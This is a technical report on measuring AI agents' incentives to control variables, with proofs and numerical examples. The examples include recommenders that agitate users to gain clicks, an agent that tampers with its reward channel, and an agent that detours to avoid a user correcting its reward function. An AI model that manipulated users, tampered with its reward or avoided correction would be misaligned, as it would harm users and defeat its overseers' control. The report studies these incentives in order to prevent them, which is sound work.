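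Finally, the two sides only have to be unequal; the right side does not have to be larger. Suppose political posts are so dull that they lose four clicks directly instead of one. Expected clicks become $4 - 4D_1 + 3D_2$. The real recommender makes only one decision, and it chooses the apolitical post, which brings 4 clicks against 3 for the political one, so it never agitates users. The ICI on opinion is still present, because apolitical posts would bring 7 clicks if users reacted as they do to politics. Agitating users would gain three clicks, but the political post needed to do it loses four directly.

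Intent, a stricter concept, distinguishes these cases. Carey adapts it from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who ask whether an agent would still prefer its policy if the effect on $X$ were guaranteed anyway. The original recommender gets 6 clicks from political posts. If users were going to be just as agitated anyway, it would switch to apolitical posts and get 7, so it posts about politics to agitate people. The recommender with dull political posts has no such intent, since it prefers apolitical posts even if users are certain to stay calm. Carey proves that intent and ICIs have the same graphical test, so we can't distinguish the two recommenders using the graph alone.

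### Which alternative decision?

The 2021 definition does not specify whether the inequality must hold for some decision $d$ or for every $d$. The 2020 definition requires that, for every optimal policy, the two sides differ for at least one alternative decision $d$ in at least one context with positive probability.

The "every $d$" reading cannot be right, because under it no model would ever have an ICI. There is always an optimal policy that picks a single decision in each context. That decision is one of the values of $d$, and replacing $X$ with its response to that decision changes nothing.

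That leaves "some $d$", which could still mean either that one $d$ has to work for all optimal policies or that each optimal policy may have its own. Suppose every political post agitates its reader, an agitated reader clicks one extra time, and a political post loses one click directly. Both posts then bring 4 clicks, so both are optimal.

- If the recommender posts politics, replacing the opinion with its response to an apolitical post lowers clicks to 3. Choosing the political post as $d$ changes nothing.
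- If it posts apolitical content, replacing the opinion with its response to a political post raises clicks to 5. Choosing the apolitical post as $d$ changes nothing.

Each policy has a $d$ that works, but no single $d$ works for both. The model therefore has an ICI under the 2020 wording, but not if the same $d$ must work for all optimal policies. The second reading would exclude an obvious influence on utility just because two policies are tied. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) restates the 2021 definition with the quantifiers explicitly in the 2020 order: for all optimal policies, there exists a $d$. If one decision is strictly best in the context, the order makes no difference.

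The 2021 paper also defines the incentive in a particular context, while in the 2020 paper the context may differ for each optimal policy. This difference doesn't change whether there is an ICI in some context. If every context had an optimal choice with no effect through $X$, the agent could combine those choices into one optimal policy with no effect in any context, and there would be no ICI under either definition. However, the version in *The Reasons that Agents Act* leaves out the context and compares averages over all contexts, so a gain in one context and a loss in another can cancel out and go undetected.

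With the 2020 wording, one can test a model for an ICI as follows:

1. Find the optimal decisions in each context that can occur.
2. For each alternative $d$, compute $X_d$ with the noise unchanged, put it in place of $X$, and recompute the expected utility under the optimal policy.
3. If some $d$ changes the expected utility, there is an ICI in that context. When several decisions tie for best, this must hold for each of them and for every lottery between them.

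Testing variables one at a time can miss an incentive. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 if at least one of two sensors reads 1, and both sensors copy its decision. The agent chooses 1. Replacing either sensor's reading with 0 doesn't change the utility, because the other still reads 1. So there is no ICI on either sensor, although the agent gets all its utility by influencing them. Carey's thesis extends the definition to sets of variables, and there is an ICI on the set of both sensors, because replacing both readings with 0 lowers the utility to 0.

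### The graphical test and its proof

A graph with a single decision admits an ICI on $X$ exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node:

$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U.$$

The dashed arrows stand for paths of any length, including zero, so $X$ may be the utility node. Unlike the test for value of control, this test does not need the minimal reduction, because the reduction only removes arrows into the decision, and a path that starts at the decision cannot return to it.

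To show that the test is sound, suppose the graph has no directed path from $D$ through $X$ to a utility node. Then either no directed path leads from $D$ to $X$, or none leads from $X$ to a utility node, since if both existed, joining them would give a path we assumed the graph lacks.

In the first case, the decision cannot change $X$. If a node is not downstream of $D$, neither are its parents. We can therefore follow the arrows through the graph and see that, with the noise fixed, each such node keeps the same value under every decision, so $X_d = X$. In the second case, $X_d$ may differ from $X$, but changing $X$ cannot affect the utility. In both cases $U_{X_d} = U$ for every value of the noise, so the expected utilities are equal in every context.

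This half of the proof does not assume that the policy is optimal, so if the path is missing, even a badly trained agent cannot gain or lose utility through $X$.

To prove completeness, suppose the path exists. In Everitt and colleagues' copying model, each node on the path copies the node before it and every other node is 0, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which gives a utility of 1. Let $d = 0$. Then $X_d = 0$, the later nodes copy that 0, and utility falls to 0.

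The agent's observations are not on the path, so they are all 0, and only one context can occur. The equality fails in that context under the only optimal policy, as the definition requires.

In Everitt and colleagues' diagram of a content recommender, the user's original opinions affect both the clicks and the opinions the user holds after seeing the posts. The original opinions admit positive value of control but no ICI, because the posts come too late to change them. The later opinions and the clicks both admit an ICI. Similarly, a lecturer who wants good test results would benefit from healthier students, but deciding whether to put a lecture online does not affect who falls ill.

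The test also explains a proposal for making question-answering systems safer. Suppose people ask a system whether a company will go bankrupt and reward it if it is right. If investors read a prediction of bankruptcy and pull out, they may cause the bankruptcy. The graph has a path from the answer through the state of the world to the reward. Armstrong suggested tossing a coin for each question. If it lands heads, people read the answer, but the reward is always 0. If it lands tails, nobody reads the answer, and the reward depends on whether it was right.

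Everitt and colleagues analysed this proposal in 2019, before they had the concept of an ICI. They concluded that whenever the system has an incentive to influence the world, it lacks the ability. On heads, the state of the world cannot affect the reward, and on tails, the answer cannot affect the state of the world. Neither graph contains a path from the answer through the state of the world to the reward, so neither admits an ICI. On tails, however, the state of the world still has value of control, because the system would benefit if the world could be made to match its answer.

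### Neither property implies the other

Everitt and colleagues describe an ICI as a refinement of value of control, which is accurate for graphs. A path from $D$ through $X$ to $U$ includes a path from $X$ to $U that avoids $D$, and that path remains in the minimal reduction. Every graph that admits an ICI on $X$ therefore also admits positive value of control for $X$.

In a particular model, though, either can be present without the other. Four models with the graph $D \to X \to U$ cover all the combinations. All the variables take the values 0 and 1.

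| Rule for $X$ | Rule for $U$ | Value of control | ICI on $X$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | $U = X$ | 1 | No |
| Copies the decision | $U = X$ | 0 | Yes |
| Matches the decision 80% of the time | $U = X$ | 0.2 | Yes |
| Copies the decision | Always 0 | 0 | No |

In the first model the agent would benefit from setting $X$ to 1, but nothing it does changes $X$. Everitt and colleagues use a model of this kind in their 2021 proof about value of control, though that part of the proof mistakenly ends with "instrumental control incentive" instead of "value of control". In an example from Carey's thesis, the graph also rules out an ICI. A player earns 1 for correctly guessing how a fair coin has landed. Being able to place the coin heads up would raise the expected score from 0.5 to 1, so control of the coin is worth 0.5, but the player's guess cannot affect how the coin landed.

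The second model comes from the completeness proof for ICIs. The agent chooses 1, which makes $X$ equal 1 and gives the maximum utility, so setting $X$ directly would not increase utility. Yet all of the agent's utility comes from its influence on $X$. An analyst who looked only for positive value of control would overlook $X$.

### When the agent has partial control

The third model belongs to a family that connects these extremes. Let $X$ match the decision with probability $p$, where $p$ is between 0.5 and 1, and let $U = X$. The agent chooses 1 and gets an expected utility of $p$. If $p$ were below 0.5, it would choose 0 instead.

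The best intervention sets $X$ to 1, which raises utility to 1, so

$$\text{VoC}(X) = 1 - p.$$

For the ICI, let $d = 0$. With the same noise, $X_0$ is 0 whenever $X$ would have matched the decision and 1 whenever it would not, so expected utility is $1 - p$. The natural indirect effect is the change in expected utility when $X$ responds to another decision and everything off the paths through $X$ stays as it was. Its size here is

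$$\left|\mathbb{E}[U_{X_0}] - \mathbb{E}[U]\right| = p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1.$$

| $p$ | Value of control | Size of the indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

As the agent's control over $X$ improves, the value of control falls and the indirect effect rises twice as fast. At $p = 0.5$ there is no ICI, even though changing the decision would flip $X$ in every case. The definition compares only expected utilities, and these are equal because half of the flips raise utility and half lower it.

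The same trade-off appears whenever the decision affects utility only through $X$ and the agent observes nothing. Let $V_0$ be the expected utility under the alternative decision and $V_{\max}$ the expected utility when $X$ takes its best possible value. Then

$$\text{VoC}(X) = V_{\max} - V^*, \qquad \text{indirect effect} = V^* - V_0.$$

The indirect effect measures how much the agent's influence has already raised its utility, while the value of control measures how much further perfect influence could raise it.

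The value of control and the indirect effect can also move in the same direction. If the utility at stake shrinks, both shrink. In the first recommender, where an agitated user clicks five extra times, both are 3 clicks. In the second, where such a user clicks only two extra times, the value of control is 1.8 clicks and the indirect effect is 1.2.

Value of control and the indirect effect can move in opposite directions when the agent's influence changes. Suppose the first recommender gets access to more provocative political posts, which agitate every user instead of six in ten. Its optimal value rises from 6 to 8 clicks, while the most it could get with full control over opinion is still 9. The value of control therefore falls from 3 to 1, and the indirect effect rises from 3 to 5. A designer who used value of control to measure the incentive to agitate users would conclude that it had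 shrunk to a third, even though the system can now agitate every user.

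## Putting a number on an instrumental control incentive

The definition of an instrumental control incentive (ICI) only determines whether an incentive exists. A recommender whose political posts agitate six users in ten has an ICI on opinion, and so does one whose posts agitate everybody. Recent work still uses the definition this way. *MONA* (2025) describes a method for training agents that plan only one step ahead and rely on an overseer's approval for foresight. It proves that such an agent has no control incentive on any state after the one its action directly leads to, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can have one on every later state. The theorem doesn't measure the size of any incentive that remains.

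The size of an instrumental control incentive on $X$ can be measured in two ways. The natural indirect effect is calculated with the agent's policy held fixed. The loss from frozen influence is how much the agent would lose if $X$ stopped responding to it and the agent could adapt its policy.

### The natural indirect effect

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) defines the natural indirect effect for a cause that affects an outcome both directly and through other variables. In one example, a firm bluffs a competitor into believing that the firm has made a certain decision. The competitor reacts as if the decision were real, but nothing else about the firm changes. The resulting change in the firm's profit is the decision's indirect effect through the competitor.

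The calculation needs a reference decision, which stays in force, and an alternative, which only the intermediate variable responds to. For an incentive, the reference is what the optimal policy $\pi^*$ does and the alternative is some other decision $d$:

$$\text{NIE}_d(X) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}] - V^*.$$

Everitt and colleagues, and Carey and colleagues in a footnote, point out that an ICI corresponds to an effect of this kind under all optimal policies. The effect is therefore an obvious candidate for measuring the size of the incentive. With the apolitical post as the alternative, the effect is −3 clicks for the first recommender and −1.2 for the second.

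A negative effect means that the agent benefits from the way $X$ responds to its actual decision. A positive effect means that $X$ would respond more favourably to another decision, which the agent rejects for other reasons. For example, the recommender with dull political posts has an effect of +3 clicks, as large as the first recommender's, but it leaves its users calm. A positive effect is possible only if the decision also affects utility through a path that avoids $X$. Otherwise, $X$'s response to $d$ would give the agent exactly the utility of choosing $d$, which cannot exceed that of an optimal decision.

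Statisticians often subtract in the other order, as the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) does, which makes the first recommender's effect +3. With that order, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. A political post gains 3 clicks through opinion and loses 1 directly, so it brings 2 more clicks than an apolitical post.

The textbook also notes that the sum fails if one holds the wrong decision fixed. Suppose agitated users click five extra times on political posts but no extra times on apolitical ones. The change in opinion is still worth 3 clicks if the post stays political, but nothing if it stays apolitical. In the second case, adding the direct loss of 1 click gives −1 instead of the correct total of 2. To measure an incentive, one holds the optimal decision fixed, so the size here is 3 clicks.

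### Alternatives, contexts and ties

When more than two decisions are possible, the designer has to choose which alternative to compare against. They can use one that seems harmless, such as showing an apolitical post, or compute the effect for every $d$ and report the largest. The largest effect matches the definition of an ICI, which requires only that some alternative makes a difference.

If the agent observes something before deciding, one computes the effect in each context and weights it by the context's probability:

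$$\text{NIE}_d(X) = \sum_{pa^D} P(pa^D)\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa^D] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa^D]\right).$$

For the recommender that can recognise the 60% of users whom politics would agitate, the effect is −5 clicks for each of those users and 0 for the rest, so the average is −3 clicks per user.

The average effect can be zero even when there is an incentive, because positive and negative effects can cancel. Suppose an apolitical post gets 4 clicks from each user, and a political post gets 3 more directly but also agitates everyone. Agitation adds 2 clicks for half the users and removes 2 for the other half, and the recommender knows which users are which. It shows political posts to both groups, since they get 9 clicks per user in the first group and 5 in the second. If the posts stayed political but opinions responded as they would to an apolitical post, every user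 would click 7 times. The effect is therefore −2 for the first group and +2 for the second, which averages to 0. Averaging the sizes without their signs gives 2, so both figures are worth reporting.

When several policies are optimal, the number that matches the definition is the smallest size that any of them gives. For example, the recommender's two posts tie at 4 clicks. If it always shows one post, the effect of the other has size 1. Tossing a coin between them is also optimal and gives a size of 0.5 for either post, which is the smallest possible.

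Under this rule, a small change in clicks can make the size jump. When the first recommender can also show a quiz, the smallest size is 0 if the quiz brings 6 clicks and 3 if it brings 5.9. In both cases, the recommender could stop agitating users and lose almost no clicks. The natural indirect effect doesn't capture how small this loss is because it keeps the policy fixed.

### The loss from frozen influence

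To let the agent adapt, choose a baseline decision $d_0$, hold $X$ at its response to $d_0$, and find the best policy again:

$$L_{d_0}(X) = V^* - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{X_{d_0}}].$$

This is the most utility the agent would give up to keep its influence over $X$. The computation has four steps:

1. Solve the model as it stands and record $V^*$.
2. Compute $X_{d_0}$ for every value of the noise.
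3. Put $X_{d_0}$ in place of $X$, leave everything else alone, and find the best policy.
4. Subtract its expected utility from $V^*$.

If the baseline is an apolitical post, the first recommender's users stay calm whatever they see. A political post then brings 3 clicks and an apolitical one 4, so the recommender switches to apolitical posts and its loss is $6 - 4 = 2$. The second recommender also drops to 4 clicks, so its loss is $4.2 - 4 = 0.2$. By this measure the first incentive is ten times as strong as the second, while the natural indirect effects differ by a factor of only 2.5. With the 5.9-click quiz available, the first recommender would lose only 0.1, and with the 6-click quiz it would lose nothing.

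The agent can always keep its old policy after the freeze, so its loss is never greater than the fall in utility that the natural indirect effect records:

$$L_{d_0}(X) \le -\text{NIE}_{d_0}(X).$$

The gap between them is the value of being able to adapt, which is 1 click for both recommenders.

Freezing influence over a variable leaves the variable's other causes in place, while fixing the variable overrides them. In Pearl's example of a drug that causes headaches, removing this side effect does not eliminate patients' headaches, because they also get headaches for other reasons. Similarly, if the news agitated some users whatever the recommender showed them, they would still be agitated after the freeze. A hard intervention that set every user to calm would remove that agitation too, so the loss would include utility that never came from the recommender's influence.

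### Choosing the baseline

The baseline can change both the size and the sign of the loss.

| System | $V^*$ | Loss, apolitical baseline | Loss, political baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recommender | 6 | 2 | −1 |
| Second recommender | 4.2 | 0.2 | −1 |
| Dull political posts | 4 | 0 | −3 |

A negative loss means that the agent would be better off with $X$ frozen. With the political baseline, six users in ten become agitated even if they see an apolitical post. The first recommender can then show apolitical posts and get $4 + 5 \times 0.6 = 7$ clicks, one more than before. When the baseline is the agent's own optimal decision, the loss cannot be positive, because the agent can still make that decision and get $V^*$. To measure how much an agent relies on influencing $X$, one should therefore choose a baseline that leaves $X$ alone, such as doing nothing or following a policy the designers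 already trust.

The agent's own policy is still a useful baseline for the test for intent, which *The Reasons that Agents Act* also uses. The first recommender passes that test because it could get 7 clicks instead of 6 if its users were just as agitated anyway. Having to agitate them itself reduces its clicks by 1.

Carey adds a reverse test, subtractive intent, which keeps the optimal policy but holds $X$ at its response to a worse policy. It then checks whether utility falls at least as low as under the worse policy. The first recommender passes this test too, because its clicks fall from 6 to 3, below the 4 it would get by always showing apolitical posts. Both tests compute the utilities needed to measure the incentive's size, but use them only to check whether a threshold has been crossed.

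### Path-specific objectives

The closest published idea to the loss from frozen influence is a training method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022). The method is designed for *delicate* variables, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The method trains the agent to maximise only the part of its effect on reward that does not pass through the delicate variable. Up to a constant, this objective is the utility the agent would get if the delicate variable responded to a default action. The formula for the loss maximises the same quantity.

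In their simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way always earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10 if it is clear, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. If the agent's calculations keep the person's position fixed at "on the path", the short way earns nothing, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1. The loss from frozen influence is therefore 9. The natural indirect effect is −10, because an agent that stuck to its original plan would push, find the path still blocked and earn nothing. The value of control is 0, because the agent can already move the person without losing any reward.

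Farquhar and colleagues discuss several ways to choose the default, which can also serve as baselines for measurement. They prefer to simulate how the delicate variable would develop under a trusted policy. If that is too difficult, one can write down a rule for how the variable usually changes, or keep it at its current value if one expects little change. The imagined value must not depend on the agent's action, or the agent will again have an incentive to control the variable.

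The method removes the reason to influence a variable, but the agent may still influence it by accident and then exploit the result. When the ice-cream agent takes a random action one time in ten, it sometimes pushes the person into the river by mistake and then takes the short way. Its average reward rises from 1 to 1.43.

In a simulation where users grow more interested in whatever topics they see, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, and it did not meaningfully reduce the accuracy of the recommendations. Even random recommendations caused some drift. A variable may therefore change even when the loss is zero, which means that the agent gains nothing by influencing the variable.

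Carey has a separate concept for such changes, the impact incentive, which compares a variable's value under the optimal policy with its value under a baseline policy. It measures how far the variable moves, so it is weak evidence of motive. Relative to a baseline of apolitical posts, both of the original recommenders change the opinions of six users in ten, even though one would lose 2 clicks without that influence and the other only 0.2.

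None of these works defines the fall in optimal value as a measure of incentive strength. "Loss from frozen influence" is this report's working name for such a measure. It takes the frozen response from path-specific objectives and the comparison of two optimal values from the value of control.

### Influence already used and influence still lacking

The loss from frozen influence and the value of control both start from $V^*$, so they fit together. Write $V_{\text{frozen}}$ for the best value with $X$ held at its response to $d_0$, and $V_{\text{control}}$ for the best value when the agent can also choose the rule for $X$. Then

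$$\underbrace{(V^* - V_{\text{frozen}})}_{\text{loss from frozen influence}} + \underbrace{(V_{\text{control}} - V^*)}_{\text{value of control}} = V_{\text{control}} - V_{\text{frozen}}.$$

The loss is the value of the influence the agent already uses, and the value of control is the value of the influence it still lacks. Their sum does not depend on $V^*$.

For the first recommender, the sum is $2 + 3 = 5$ clicks, which is also $9 - 4$. With the more provocative posts that agitate everyone, the loss rises to 4 and the value of control falls to 1, so the sum stays at 5. Agitated users are worth as much as before, but the recommender now captures four fifths of that value instead of two fifths. For the second recommender, the sum is $0.2 + 1.8 = 2$, so it captures a tenth of the value.

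These shares make sense only if neither term is negative. The value of control is never negative, but the loss can be if the baseline is favourable to the agent. Their sum still cannot be negative if the decision affects $X$ only by a direct arrow, because the rules the agent could choose for $X$ include "respond as if the decision were $d_0$".

With a longer path, even the sum of the loss and the value of control can be negative. Suppose an agent can switch on a sensor, which lowers its utility by 0.2. The sensor reads a fair coin if it is on and shows 0 if it is off. A display copies the sensor, and the agent gets 1 if the display matches the coin. The agent switches the sensor on and gets 0.8 in total. Choosing the rule for the display adds nothing, because the display's only input is the sensor, which must be on to be useful. But if the display is held at its response to "on", it matches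 the coin even when the sensor is off, and the agent gets 1. The loss is therefore −0.2 and the value of control is 0, so their sum is −0.2. In such a model, one should report the two terms separately and leave out the share.

### When probability tables do not fix the answer

The value of control depends only on the probability tables, meaning the probabilities of each variable given its parents. For the natural indirect effect and the loss from frozen influence, the tables are sometimes enough too. If the decision affects $X$ directly, and nothing between the decision and $X$ has another route to utility, a formula of Pearl's applies. For an agent that observes nothing and always chooses $d^*$, it is

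$$\text{NIE}_d(X) = \sum_x \mathbb{E}[U \mid d^*, x]\,\big(P(x \mid d) - P(x \mid d^*)\big).$$

For the first recommender, a political post brings 8 clicks from an agitated user and 3 from a calm one. Switching the response from political to apolitical lowers the probability of agitation by 0.6 and raises the probability of calm by 0.6, so the effect is $-0.6 \times 8 + 0.6 \times 3 = -3$, as before. The formula requires the noise variables to be independent, an assumption built into every SCIM. If a hidden trait made some users both easier to agitate and quicker to click, the tables would no longer be enough to calculate the effect.

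Even with independent noise, the answer can depend on the functions behind the tables. Suppose the decision $D$ has an arrow into $W$, $X$ copies $W$, and utility is 1 if $X$ equals $W$ and 0 otherwise. Let $W$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability under either decision. Two mechanisms fit this description. In the first, $W$ is the result of a fair coin toss, regardless of $D$. In the second, $W$ is $D$ XOR the coin, which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1.

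| Coin | First mechanism: $W$ if $D=0$ | First mechanism: $W$ if $D=1$ | Second mechanism: $W$ if $D=0$ | Second mechanism: $W$ if $D=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two mechanisms have identical probability tables and give the same results in every experiment that sets $D$, $W$ or $X$. Utility is always 1, so every policy is optimal. Suppose the agent chooses $D=1$ but $X$ responds as if $D=0$. Under the first mechanism, $X$ still equals $W$, so the natural indirect effect is 0. Under the second, $X$ takes the value $W$ would have had with $D=0$, which is always the opposite of $W$'s actual value. Utility falls to 0, so the effect is −1. If the decision changes $W$ for only some coin tosses, the effect can be anywhere between −1 and 0.

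The loss from frozen influence is 0 in both models, because the agent can choose $D=0$ and make $W$ match again. With a bonus of 0.2 for choosing $D=1$, the optimal value becomes 1.2 in both models. If $X$ is held at its response to $D=0$, the agent can still get 1.2 under the first mechanism, so the loss is 0. Under the second, it must choose between the match and the bonus and can get at most 1, so the loss is 0.2.

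In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) worked out exactly when this problem arises. They call a variable like $W$ a *recanting witness* because it has to take the value it would have under one decision along one path, and the value it would have under a different decision along another. Experiments can never show both values in the same case. For an effect through $X$, there is a recanting witness whenever some variable between the decision and $X$ also has a path to utility that avoids $X$. If there is no recanting witness and the noise is independent, experiments determine the effect.

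Their proof also uses two models that no experiment can tell apart. In both, a variable is 1 with probability 2/3 under one setting of its cause and 1/3 under the other. Changing the cause flips the variable in every case in the first model, but in only a third of cases in the second. Avin and colleagues note that linear models are an exception, because in them the effect along each path can be determined even with a recanting witness.

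The problem is common in models with several time steps. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an action typically changes some ordinary part of the world, which later affects both the delicate variable and the reward. They conclude that experiments cannot generally determine path-specific effects beyond a single step. One can still calculate these effects in a simulator, because its functions are known, and sometimes bound them under milder assumptions.

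Statisticians who study indirect effects in people face the same difficulty. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect* (2025) describes a substitute they sometimes use, interventional effects, which avoid nested counterfactuals. Each person gets a random draw from the distribution of $X$ under each decision, rather than the value $X$ would have had for that person, and the results are compared. In the coin example, a random draw matches $W$ half the time whichever decision it comes from, so the interventional effect is 0 under both mechanisms. Experiments can determine this effect, but it misses the incentive under the second mechanism.

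### Which number to use

In this table the alternative and the baseline are both the apolitical post.

| Question | Number | First recommender | Second recommender | Do probability tables fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much would the agent gain if it could set $X$ to one fixed value? | Value of do | 3 | 1.8 | Yes |
| How much would it gain if it could choose the rule for $X$? | Value of control | 3 | 1.8 | Yes |
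| How would its utility change if $X$ responded to another decision and its policy stayed the same? | Natural indirect effect | −3 | −1.2 | Only without a recanting witness |
| How much would it lose if $X$ stopped responding to it and it could adapt? | Loss from frozen influence | 2 | 0.2 | Only without a recanting witness |
| How much better is full control of $X$ than frozen influence? | Loss from frozen influence plus value of control | 5 | 2 | Only without a recanting witness |

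## Worked example: an agent that can tamper with its reward

The content recommenders could gain by changing their users. An agent can also gain by changing the process that computes its reward, since it then no longer needs to do its task to get that reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) used causal influence diagrams to work out which objectives give an agent a reason to do this. Their analysis uses only the graph. With a small numerical model, we can also measure the size of the incentive, although different measures give very different results.

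### Tampering with the reward function and with its inputs

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Usually a program computes the reward from information about the world, such as camera images. *Reward function tampering* changes this program, or the feedback that people use to update it. *Input tampering* gives the program false information without changing the program itself. For example, a self-driving car might stop driving after discovering a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived.

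An agent can also get unintended reward without interfering with anything, by reaching states that a badly written reward function scores highly. "Reward hacking" is the usual term for getting unintended reward in any of these ways.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate function tampering with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks instead. The user corrects it if the agent walks past. Two tiles flip the sign of the reward for rocks and for diamonds. An ordinary optimal agent uses the tiles to make both rewards positive, then pushes both rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

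In the version with input tampering, the agent can stick fake pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering its whole view with them and walking to the goal area. Both diagrams have a path from an action to a later reward through the thing the agent tampers with, so both admit an instrumental control incentive on it.

### Three measures of the same incentive

Suppose an agent chooses once between working ($D=0$) and tampering ($D=1$). Work completes the task ($W=1$) with probability 0.8. Tampering leaves the task undone and alters the reward channel ($X=1$) with probability $q$. An intact channel pays 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. An altered channel pays $M$ whether or not the task is complete:

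$$W = (1-D)\,\varepsilon_W, \qquad X = D\,\varepsilon_X, \qquad U = (1-X)\,W + X M.$$

The noise variables $\varepsilon_W$ and $\varepsilon_X$ are independent and equal 1 with probabilities 0.8 and $q$, respectively. Working yields 0.8 on average and tampering yields $qM$, so an optimal agent tampers if $qM$ is greater than 0.8. The baseline $d_0$ is to work, which never alters the channel.

Take $M=1$ and $q=0.5$ first.

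1. **Optimal value.** Working brings 0.8 and tampering brings $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. The agent works, and $V^* = 0.8$.
2. **Value of control.** A rule that alters the channel whatever the agent does guarantees a utility of 1, and no rule does better. The value of control is $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$.
3. **Natural indirect effect.** The agent keeps working, but the channel responds as if it had tampered. Half the time the channel is altered and pays 1. Otherwise it is intact and pays 0.8 on average. Expected utility is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$, so the effect is $0.9 - 0.8 = +0.1$.
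4. **Loss from frozen influence.** The channel stays intact, as it would if the agent worked. The agent can still work and get 0.8, so it loses nothing.

When $q$ rises to 0.9, tampering has an expected utility of 0.9, so the agent tampers and $V^* = 0.9$. Full control over the channel still guarantees 1, so the value of control is $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$. For the indirect effect, the alternative decision is now to work. The agent still tampers, but the channel stays intact, as it would if the agent worked. The task is not done and the tampering has no effect, so utility falls to 0 and the indirect effect is −0.9. If the agent can adapt to an intact channel, it works and gets 0.8, so the loss from frozen influence is $0.9 - 0.8 = 0.1$.

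Finally, suppose the altered channel gives a reward of $M=10$ but tampering succeeds only one time in ten. Tampering has an expected reward of $0.1 \times 10 = 1$, which is again better than working. The value of control is $10 - 1 = 9$, the indirect effect is $0 - 1 = -1$, and the loss is $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$.

| $M$ | $q$ | Optimal decision | $V^*$ | Value of control | Indirect effect | Loss from frozen influence |
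|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Work | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | Tamper | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | Tamper | 1.0 | 9.0 | −1.0 | 0.2 |

Only the loss from frozen influence tracks the agent's choice and how much depends on it. Freezing the channel makes tampering worthless and leaves the value of working unchanged, so the best the agent can then do is always 0.8. The loss is therefore

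$$L_{\text{work}}(X) = \max(0,\; qM - 0.8),$$

which is the advantage of tampering over working if there is one, and zero if there isn't.

The value of control falls when the agent's own influence grows, as it did with the more provocative political posts. It halves between the first two rows, even though the agent switches from working to tampering.

The indirect effect is not zero in the first row, even though the agent leaves the channel alone. In this model, its sign distinguishes working from tampering, but its size is a poor measure of how close the decision was. With $M=1$, the two decisions tie at $q=0.8$. As $q$ passes this value, the effect jumps from +0.16 to −0.8 because it is calculated with the policy held fixed. The loss, by contrast, rises smoothly from zero.

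For any $M$ of at least 0.8, the value of control is

$$\text{VoC}(X) = M - \max(0.8,\; qM).$$

This formula uses the full ceiling $M$ because the hypothetical wizard alters the channel with certainty. When the agent decides whether to tamper, it multiplies $M$ by $q$. Suppose an altered channel gives a reward of 1,000, but tampering succeeds once in 2,000 attempts. Tampering then yields 0.5 on average, so the agent works and the loss is 0, yet the value of control is 999.2. The value of control would be the same if tampering were impossible. If $M$ is the largest number the reward register can hold, the value of control mostly measures the size of the register.

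The loss and the value of control add up to $M - 0.8$ in every row. In the last row the sum is 9.2. The agent gains only 0.2 of this, or about 2%, but that is enough to make it abandon the task. The loss measures what the agent gains by tampering, which can be much less than what its designers lose. With $M=1$ and $q=0.81$, the agent gains 0.01 and the probability that it completes the task falls from 0.8 to 0.

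### Scoring futures by the current reward function

Everitt and colleagues trace one remedy to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward function. The agent predicts what would happen under different plans and scores every prediction with the reward function it has when it chooses. Let $S_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ the reward function in force then. An ordinary agent choosing at time $k$ maximises the expected value of the first sum below, and an agent with the remedy uses the second:

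$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. In the tampering model, the current reward function gives 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, so utility becomes $U = W$ and the arrow from $X$ to $U$ disappears. The expected utility is then 0.8 for working and 0 for tampering, whatever the values of $q$ and $M$.

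- No rule for the channel can raise the optimal value above 0.8, so the value of control is 0.
- Replacing the channel's state with its response to another decision leaves $W$ unchanged, so the indirect effect is 0.
- With the channel frozen, the agent still gets 0.8 by working, so the loss is 0.

In the two settings where the agent used to tamper, it now chooses to work. The designers don't need to estimate $q$ or $M$ to know this, since the graph has no path from the channel to utility.

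However, leaving out the arrow requires three assumptions about the world. The reward function must be private, meaning that nothing outside the agent responds to it directly. Otherwise the agent might change it for some other purpose, such as convincing others that it will cooperate. The reward must also depend on the state of the world, not on which reward function is installed. Finally, the agent must have a reward function that it can apply to predicted states, which is easier to arrange when a program computes the reward than when a human presses a reward button.

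Another difficulty arises when the agent makes more than one decision, because a changed reward function will guide its later actions, and those actions affect its score under the current function. Suppose the current function gives 1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. The agent can walk past the user, who corrects the function, or avoid the correction by taking a detour that lowers its reward by 0.1. It then collects one object, choosing the kind that gives more reward under the function it has at that point.

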